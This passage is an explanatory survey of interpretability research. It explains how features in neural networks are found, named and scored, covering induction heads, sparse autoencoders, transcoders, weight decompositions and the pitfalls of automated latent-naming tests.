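# Cataloguing neural network features and explaining how training produced them

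## Features, training and the questions asked about them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the architecture (how the parts connect), the data and the training procedure, and the procedure sets the weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, the designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability research tries to find out what the model learned. In most of this work, researchers look for features inside a trained network (one might track curves in a picture, another Korean text), name them and work out how they combine. A smaller group of studies investigates why training produced those features and not others. The two tasks need different evidence, and it is easy to mistake a description of the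 features for an explanation of why training produced them.

### Activations, attention heads and training

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities in layers. The numbers that one layer computes for one input are its *activation*, which researchers treat as a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. A neuron is one coordinate of that space, and a *direction* is any fixed mixture of coordinates. If $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$ and $\phi$ is a direction of length one, the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ measures how far the activation extends along $\phi$. Researchers call a property linearly represented when, roughly, this projection tracks the property and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activation shifts the output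 to match. Barez and colleagues treat linear representation as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token position, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $m_\ell$ comes from a block that transforms each position separately, and $a_\ell$ comes from the *attention heads*, which move information between positions. A head computes a vector called a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to that one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position, or the more it "attends" there. The head then adds the weighted values to the current position's stream.

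Training starts from random weights, the *initialisation*. The training program runs a batch of text through the model and computes the loss, which is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. It then works out, for every weight at once, which small change would lower the loss. *Gradient descent* makes that change and repeats:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

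where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Nothing in $L$ mentions curves or cats. Whatever features the network ends up with came out of these steps, given that data, that architecture and that starting point.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small models on a billion tokens each and saved 30 checkpoints per model, spaced most closely near the start. They also repeated six of their set-ups with two more random seeds to check whether their results depended on the seed.

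### The "Zoom In" proposal

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave feature cataloguing much of its present form in *Zoom In*. They proposed studying a neural network as a natural scientist studies an organism, by making small, falsifiable claims about its parts. They made three claims, modelled on early cell theory. The first is that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into *circuits*, sets of units that together carry out an identifiable computation. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They labelled all three speculative, and noted that one of the three founding claims about cells, from 1839, had turned out badly wrong.

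Most of their examples came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. One of its layers contains a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. They synthesised images that excite the neurons most, collected the photographs that do the same, and drew artificial curves to test them. When they rotated images, one neuron stopped responding as the neuron for the next orientation started. They also worked out the detection algorithm from the incoming weights, checked that later neurons for circles and spirals use the outputs as expected, and built a working imitation by setting weights by hand.

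That is a high standard of evidence, but all of it concerns the finished network. The same essay describes a circuit that detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then merges them. A cruder detector that ignored the arrangement of eyes and snout would have been easy to form. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent had found the more elaborate solution, but they did not try to explain why it had.

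A catalogue of one network's features applies to other networks only to the extent that universality holds. If it held in its strongest form, researchers could compile what the essay calls a "periodic table of visual features". If it mostly failed, they would have to pick a few important models and start again whenever those changed. The evidence in 2020 was anecdotal, by the essay's own account. Researchers had found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network.

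### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to catalogue. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the images that excite it show no shared property. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a language model neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons also make circuits harder to interpret, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each combines 25 possible connections between meanings.

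The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Olah and colleagues observed something like this between two layers of InceptionV1. The first has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels, and the next spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

A toy case with three features, represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, shows why superposition can work. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the right answer. If the first two are present together, each at strength 1, interference reduces both readings to 0.5. Superposition therefore causes little error when features seldom occur together. High-dimensional spaces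 can also hold far more features than the plane with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

For large language models this is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and they cite work by Lecomte and others in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

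### Two meanings of "feature"

If neurons are the wrong unit, the catalogue must list something else, usually called a feature, but researchers use that word in different ways. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two notions of a feature. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies internal computation, a feature is any meaningful information that one can extract from activations. Depending on the author, it may be a neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary or a node in a circuit. In causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, a feature is a variable of the process that generated the data. Hidden factors $z$ produce the observations through some function, $x = g(z)$, and the researcher tries to recover $z$.

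The difference matters because only the second notion provides a correct answer that a method can fail to find. Suppose that topic and sentiment always change together in a collection of reviews. Joshi and colleagues note that a method relying on such variation cannot separate the two, even if they are separate variables in the world. A direction recovered from that data might still be a usable feature in the first sense.

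*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes another distinction between senses of "feature". The word sometimes refers to the internal thing that does the representing (the vehicle) and sometimes to the property it represents (the content), such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

From here on, *feature* means a property of the input or of the coming output that the network represents internally, often as a direction. *Latent* means one unit that an extraction method returns. The commonest such method is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many. A latent is a candidate for a feature, and it may turn out to be a poor one. (Causal representation learning uses "latent" for the hidden variables $z$, which is close to the reverse.)

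### How an induction head works

The *induction head* is an internal part of transformers that researchers understand unusually well. After a sequence "A B … A", it raises the probability of B. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found induction heads in two-layer, attention-only transformers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that ordinary attention heads learn this mechanism during ordinary training.

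*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", in which each word and the full stop are treated here as one token. The induction mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a *previous-token head*, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies the identity of that token into the current position.

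| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | nothing useful |
| 2 | cat | "The" came before |
| 3 | sat | "cat" came before |
| 4 | on | "sat" came before |
| 5 | the | "on" came before |
| 6 | mat | "the" came before |
| 7 | . | "mat" came before |
| 8 | The | "." came before |
| 9 | cat | "The" came before |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 9, its query encodes the current token, "cat". Its keys encode the information in the right-hand column, so the best match is position 3, which holds the token after the earlier "cat". The head attends to position 3 and copies the identity of the token there, which raises the probability of "sat". Once "sat" is at position 10, the same operation matches position 4 and raises the probability of "on". Repeating this operation promotes the whole continuation "sat on the mat".

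In symbols, write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$ and $e(t_i)$ for the vector that stands for it. The induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ contains the term

$$e(t_i)^\top \, W_{QK} \, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \, e(t_{j-1})$$

where $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is what the previous-token head does to the token it copies, and $W_{QK}$ compares queries with keys. If the product of the two matrices gives high scores to identical tokens, the term is large exactly when $t_{j-1} = t_i$. Elhage and colleagues call this shifting the key by one token.

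It also explains why a standard one-layer transformer has no induction heads. Without the earlier head, the score between "cat" and "sat" can depend only on those two tokens and their positions, which don't show that "sat" once followed "cat".

### Three questions about one head

*What does it respond to?* An induction head responds to a token that has occurred before. The standard test repeats a sequence of random tokens, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The *prefix-matching score* is the head's average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed that token's first occurrence. Heads' scores fall on a continuum, though Olsson and colleagues found a clear group that scored far above chance.

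Names for latents are usually based on the same kind of evidence. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that the standard automated method describes a latent using only the text that activates it. In principle, the description therefore doesn't depend on any influence the latent has on the model's behaviour.

Finding out what a feature does, its *function*, requires intervening on the network. *Ablation* removes a unit's contribution from the trained network and measures what changes. *Steering* adds or strengthens a direction while the network runs. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 attention-head ablations across some of them. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a crude gauge of how much it gains from context. In small attention-only models,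 nearly all of that gain came from induction heads. They ran no ablations on their largest models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational. Aoyama and colleagues cite a later finding by Yin and Steinhardt that a different set of heads handles learning from worked examples in the prompt.

What an attention head responds to can differ from what it does. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. On parallel text in English, French and German, it attended to the next word's equivalent in another language, and on the whole it helped to produce the translation. Describing this head as one that "responds to repeated tokens" would have been accurate but a poor guide to its function.

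*How did training come to produce it?* This is the question of *origin*, or which facts about the data, architecture, initialisation and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) led to the head. Neither the prefix-matching score nor the ablation answers it. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in the final model shows only that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint.

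Researchers can gather evidence about how a feature arose by changing the conditions and training again. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which otherwise gain little from context, then learned to use it, and deeper models learned to use it earlier than they had without the change.

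Aoyama and colleagues varied the text instead. Induction heads never formed when their models processed 16 or fewer tokens at a time. They also held the length fixed and changed how many stretches of text contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition gave stronger heads, and none appeared when only 30 per cent of the stretches had such a repeat. Wang and Murfet (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a model with three million parameters just by changing how much weight training gave to particular tokens.

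## Extracting candidate features from a trained network

Induction heads are convenient to study because the architecture already divides attention into heads, which a researcher can test one by one. Most features have no such boundary, so anyone compiling a catalogue must first decide whether each entry will be a neuron, an attention head, the direction a classifier uses for some concept, or a latent from a learned dictionary.

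### Choosing the unit

Neurons can be read directly from a network, but many of them have several meanings. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to prevent this by training networks with very few neurons active at once, but they still got polysemantic neurons, even when only one neuron could be active at a time. They explain why with a toy case. Suppose four features occur equally often and never together, each predicts a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for feature A, the network predicts A's token correctly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Gradient descent on this loss therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even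 though nothing is in superposition.

Neurons may still be better units than this suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the 50 or so most active neurons at each position and treated a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units. A neuron was about as easy to interpret as a learned latent on the inputs that activated it most, but noticeably harder over its full range of activity.

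A single attention head can also be too small a unit to contain a whole computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found computations spread over several heads of a small language model. One of these computations was attending to the previous token, which the textbook account of induction attributes to a single head.

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present and whose weights form a direction. Probes need labelled examples and only find what someone thought to look for, but they are hard to outperform at detecting a known concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a test by Kantamneni and others on 113 classification tasks, in which sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary logistic regression, a common way to train probes. The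 case for a learned dictionary is that it may find features nobody had thought to look for. According to the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the company's researchers routinely work with both dictionary latents and probe directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

To train a sparse autoencoder, a researcher first runs a large amount of text through the finished network and saves the activation $h$ at one layer for each token. A second, much simpler network then learns to rebuild those activations. Its encoder turns $h$, which has $n$ numbers, into $M$ latent activations, and its decoder turns these back into an approximation of $h$:

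$$f(h) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(h)\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which activations switch latent $i$ on. The vector $d_i$, a column of the decoder's weight matrix, is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. The two $b$ vectors are learned constants. $M$ is usually much larger than $n$, to allow for superposition.

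With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same $h$ as a mixture of the $d_i$. The loss has to favour mixtures with few active latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(h)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, increases with every unit of latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This version comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$. Earlier autoencoders prevented this by fixing the length of each $d_i$ at one.

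Finding the sparsest mixture exactly is computationally hard, and stronger algorithms than the autoencoder exist. Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder partly because it is weaker. One linear map and a ReLU are about as powerful as a layer of the network under study, so the autoencoder is less likely to recover information that the network cannot use.

The loss does not depend on what a latent means or on how the network later uses $h$. Training selects latents only for helping to reconstruct the activations sparsely. Bricken and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore use a latent's effect on the network's output as an independent check, since that effect played no part in finding the latent.

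### Three directions in a plane

The earlier illustration of superposition used three directions 120 degrees apart, which can make up a complete small autoencoder. The directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The rows of the encoder are the same three vectors, and the constants are zero.

| Truly active | Readings before ReLU | After ReLU | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
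| first direction, strength 2 | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | exact |
| first and second, strength 1 each | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | half the true vector |

No choice of encoder weights can remove the interference in the second row for every pair. The three directions sum to zero, so if the first latent is to read its own direction correctly at every strength, the contributions of the other two to its reading must sum to −1. At least one of them will therefore lower the reading whenever it occurs with the first.

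Adding a fourth latent with direction $d_4 = d_1 + d_2$, which also has length one, removes the error for this pair. Suppose the autoencoder keeps only the largest reading. When only the first direction is present, at strength 2, the readings are 2, −1, −1 and 1, and keeping the 2 rebuilds the vector exactly. When the first and second are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5, −1 and 1, and keeping the 1 also rebuilds the vector exactly. But the fourth latent stands for two features occurring together, and a catalogue would list it as a single feature. Other researchers have seen autoencoders learn such combinations in toy models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists it as an open question whether autoencoders trained on language models do the same.

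### TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty makes every latent's activation too low. If one direction is active at strength $s$ and its latent has activation $f$, the loss is $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a true strength of 2 gives an activation of 1.8.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty and limited the number of active latents directly:

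$$f(h) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the rest to zero, as in the four-latent example with $k = 1$. The main loss then contains only the reconstruction error. The researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing $k$, instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. At equal sparsity, TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ReLU ones, and the gap was wider for larger autoencoders.

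Gao and colleagues also reduced the number of *dead latents*, which stop activating during training and so stop learning. Without preventive measures, up to 90 per cent of latents died. To prevent this, they initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a small loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. In their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, only 7 per cent died.

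JumpReLU deals with a different side effect of ReLU. Imagine a latent that reads 2 when its feature is present and anything up to 0.5, through interference, when it isn't. ReLU lets the false readings through. Lowering the encoder's constant by 0.5 removes them, but then the true reading falls to 1.5. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$:

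$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\theta = 0.5$, the false readings disappear and the reading of 2 is unchanged. The penalty becomes $\lambda$ times the number of active latents (L0), whatever their strength, so it no longer lowers the readings.

A penalty that counts active latents is hard to minimize by gradient descent, because a tiny change in $\theta$ usually switches no latent on or off, so the gradient is zero. The loss averaged over very many activations does change smoothly, since a few readings always lie right at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from the readings in a narrow window around $\theta$. Raising the threshold lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ for each reading it cuts off, but also removes what that reading added to the reconstruction.

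JumpReLU reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, at least as well as TopK and often slightly better, and human and automated ratings found the latents about equally interpretable. TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, while JumpReLU lets the number vary. Both produced a few latents that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens and tended to be hard to interpret. McDougall and colleagues later eliminated these by adding a penalty on frequent activation.

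### Size, sparsity, layer and text

A wider dictionary captures features that a smaller one misses, but it also tends to split latents into finer ones. Larger networks need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Larger dictionaries also need more training data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training rose as roughly the 0.6th power of the number of latents, so ten times the latents required about four times the tokens.

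A dictionary that reconstructs activations more accurately isn't always a better catalogue of features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as $k$, the number of active latents per token, approaches the number of dimensions. In their tests on GPT-2 small, as $k$ rose, the best single latent for each of 61 known concepts matched its concept better at first and then worse, and explanations based on simple token patterns fitted the latents less well. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends about 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active per token, for finding latents connected with a behaviour.

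Researchers choose which layer to study partly to limit computation and partly by taste. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, because it is narrower than the layers of neurons and so takes less computation, and because they expected abstract features in the middle. Gao and colleagues went five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, hoping to find many features that were not yet specialised for predicting the next token. *Chessformer* (2026), which studied a chess-playing network, used only two middle layers because computing power was limited and those layers had seemed the most interpretable. Choosing layers that seem interpretable is common, so catalogues over-represent the parts of networks that people find easy to read.

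An autoencoder is unlikely to form a latent for a property that rarely occurs in its training text, which need not resemble the network's. For example, the dictionaries in one user's *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* were trained only on computer code, so they would be a poor place to look for features of poetry. McDougall and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text like Gemma 3's own pretraining data, and for the chat versions they continued training on replies that the models had written to real users' prompts. Templeton and colleagues trained only on text, yet some of their latents also responded to images of the relevant subject.

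The features a dictionary finds also depend on the span of text behind each activation. In the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson trained a dictionary on the residual stream averaged over a whole turn of conversation. In one test, the model had answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest latents of an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of a turn 77 per cent of the time, but it picked the right turn out of ten more often when given the ordinary latents (95 against 74 per cent).

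These settings matter most for questions of origin when a feature is missing from the catalogue. If a researcher finds no latent for some property at an early checkpoint, the dictionary may be too small, at the wrong layer or trained on the wrong text, so the researcher can't yet conclude that training had not produced the feature by that point.

### From one layer to public dictionaries

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the smallest network that would suit their purpose. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. They had no satisfactory single measure of success but found that more training data made the latents look sharper.

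It was unclear whether this would work on a commercial model until 2024, when Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the latents were dead. Gao and colleagues measured how much such dictionaries lose by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

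Researchers in 2026 mostly use TopK or JumpReLU, and many start from dictionaries that companies have released. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does the same for the residual streams of seven Qwen models. Some of these are *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes much wider dictionaries for the output of such blocks, each trained on about 3.2 billion tokens.

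| Dictionaries | Network | Activations | Rule | Latents in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer transformer | neurons | ReLU, L1 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | residual stream, middle layer | ReLU, L1 | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | residual stream, late layer | TopK | up to 16 million |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes | three places in every layer | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 1 million |
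| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | residual stream, every layer | TopK | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| *SAE Interprets MoE* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | expert-block output, three layers | TopK | 1,048,576 |

Google DeepMind's team has lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and offers the new suite mainly as a tool for others.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activation it receives, so its latents describe what is present at one place in the network. A *transcoder* describes a step of computation. It takes the input of a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), the block of neurons that transforms each position separately, and learns to predict the block's output through a sparse layer of latents:

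$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(h) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\, h, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \lVert \text{MLP}(h) - \hat y \rVert^2$$

The optional term $W_{\text{skip}}\,h$ handles the linear part of the block, so the latents don't have to. McDougall and colleagues found that this term improved the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. If the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents is linear, so a researcher can calculate how much one contributes to the other.

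A *cross-layer transcoder* lets a latent that reads from one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Crosscoders are a related method that shares latents between layers or checkpoints. *Circuit Tracing* presents a method that replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and maps which latents led to a given output. The experiments in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used public Qwen-3 transcoders with 163,840 latents each.

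Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 public transcoders with plain neurons and found many latents whose encoder and decoder directions both nearly matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 6 to 37 per cent of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but 58 to 83 per cent of all latent activity. The most active neurons, with one trained linear correction, also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they rebuilt the MLP output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns to rebuild evidently makes no difference to the model's predictions.

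Transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on narrow features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the text that most strongly activated the best unit. The best transcoder latent responded to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. A learned dictionary is therefore worth training for early layers or very specific features, but in late layers it makes sense to look at the neurons first. Neurons are also convenient for studying training, because a neuron has the same place in the network at every checkpoint, whereas a latent depends on a dictionary trained afterwards.

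### Decomposing the weights

All the learned units so far come from activations, which training changes only by changing the weights. The final weights are the initial weights plus the sum of all the training steps, so a catalogue whose entries are pieces of those weights would help explain how training built a feature. Latents are only indirectly related to the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues note that dictionaries and transcoders have a different functional form from the network they imitate, which makes it hard to trace their latents back to particular parameters.

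Their alternative splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, plus a remainder $\Delta$ that training keeps small:

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Infinitely many such sums give the same matrix, so the method looks for one in which the network uses as few pieces as possible on each token.

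A helper network assigns each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The training program multiplies each piece by a number between $g$ and 1, runs the altered network and compares its predictions with the original's. A piece with $g = 1$ stays intact, and one with $g = 0$ may shrink by any amount. Some multipliers are random, and an adversarial search picks others to change the predictions as much as possible. Removing all the unimportant pieces at once would be too lenient a test, because two pieces that cancel each other could be removed together without any effect, even though removing just one would change the predictions. Training also penalizes high total importance and pieces that the network uses very often.

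Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces stayed in use, and the network needed an average of 205 of them per token. Randomly shrinking the unimportant pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27 per cent of its training compute. The decomposition held up fairly well under 20 steps of adversarial search but failed completely under 160. It also achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, but the clear advantage disappeared when the team gave both methods the same training objective.

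*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) combines the two approaches to address the problem of choosing among decompositions. It decomposes activations and weights together and links each piece of a weight matrix to the activation features that it reads or writes. Cao and colleagues demonstrated the method on Qwen-3-8B, which is more than a hundred times larger than the model Bushnaq and colleagues used. Both teams analysed models that were already trained, so their methods show where a computation is in the parameters, but not when it formed during training or which data produced it.

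## Naming a feature and testing the name

A trained dictionary is a numbered list of unnamed directions. Someone has to work out what each one represents, such as reputation for latent 157 in one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. A dictionary may hold a million latents, so researchers usually have language models propose the names. A proposed name is a hypothesis, which researchers can test against the inputs that activate the latent and the latent's effect on the output.

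### From passages to a name

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the usual procedure. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a network and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they showed Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, 40 activating passages of 32 tokens. They marked the activating tokens, listed each activation's strength, and asked for a short description. For a latent active in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Naming a million latents this way would cost about $200.

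The name depends on which passages the describing model is shown. If it gets only the strongest activations, it tends to write a short, specific name that fits weaker activations badly. Sampling evenly across all strengths covers more of the latent's behaviour, but the name can become too broad to mean much. For a latent that responds strongly to watermelons and weakly to other fruit, the first method might produce "watermelon" and the second "food". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a compromise that uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range.

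A latent can also go unnamed if the text never activates it. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent were never active when they ran the text in stretches of 256 tokens. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionary, only 5 per cent were inactive.

### Scoring the name

To score a name, researchers give it to a second model along with new passages and check whether that model can predict where the latent is active. The three common tests differ in what the second model must predict. Paulo and colleagues estimated the costs below for Llama 70B judging 100 passages per latent. The last column shows how well each score's ranking agreed with human ratings of 81 names.

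| Test | What the second model predicts | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | how active the latent is at every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | whether a passage activates the latent | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens are the activating ones | $676 | 0.69 |

Running more than one test helps because a name can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a latent is active on the word "it" only in legal contracts, but its name mentions only the word. The name does well on fuzzing, because marks on "it" are right and marks on other words are wrong. It does badly on detection, because most passages contain "it", including those where the latent is inactive.

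### Rare latents and the base-rate problem

A name can score well on such a test and still be nearly useless for predicting where the latent is active in ordinary text. Suppose a judge using the name accepts 90 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active and 5 per cent of the others. In a balanced test with 100 tokens of each kind, the judge makes 90 correct acceptances and 5 false ones. The judge's *precision*, the share of its acceptances that are correct, is 90/95, or about 95 per cent.

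Now suppose that the latent is active on one token in 10,000. A million tokens of ordinary text contain 100 active ones, of which the judge finds 90. It also accepts 5 per cent of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 tokens. Precision falls to 90/50,085, or about 0.2 per cent. In general, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and a latent active on a fraction $p$ of tokens,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

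For half of the judge's acceptances to be correct, $f$ would have to be about 0.009 per cent. A test with 100 inactive examples cannot measure a rate that low. Even if the judge accepted none of them, a true rate of 3 per cent would still be plausible, and precision could be as low as 0.3 per cent.

Latents normally activate this rarely. Paulo and colleagues put activating contexts at less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant text for each latent. Standard tests still use equal numbers of activating and other contexts. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, which documents one of the scores on a large public database, describes a test that uses 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts and averages the accuracy on the two groups. The judge in the example would score 0.925 on this test however rarely the latent activated. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used five activating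 texts and five random ones per latent.

The 5 per cent is an illustration, and a real judge may reject random text much more reliably, since most of it has nothing to do with the name. Errors on near misses are more informative, but random sampling seldom includes such passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds inactive passages in which a latent with a similar direction is active. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses separate tests for names that are too broad and too narrow. In one, a model writes text to fit the name, and if the name is too broad, the model produces text that doesn't activate the latent. In another, a model matches the name against known activating passages, and a name that is too narrow misses some of them. Breadth matters most when someone uses a name to search a large body of text, for example to choose a target for tracing training data.

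### Shortcuts and noise in the scores

In some test sets, a scorer can find the right answers without using the name. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. In 91.3 per cent of the activating examples, the passage was centred on the token with the strongest activation. A rule that ignored the name and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the names. The stored tests do not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. With randomly placed marks in the inactive examples, the rule would have scored 0.880.

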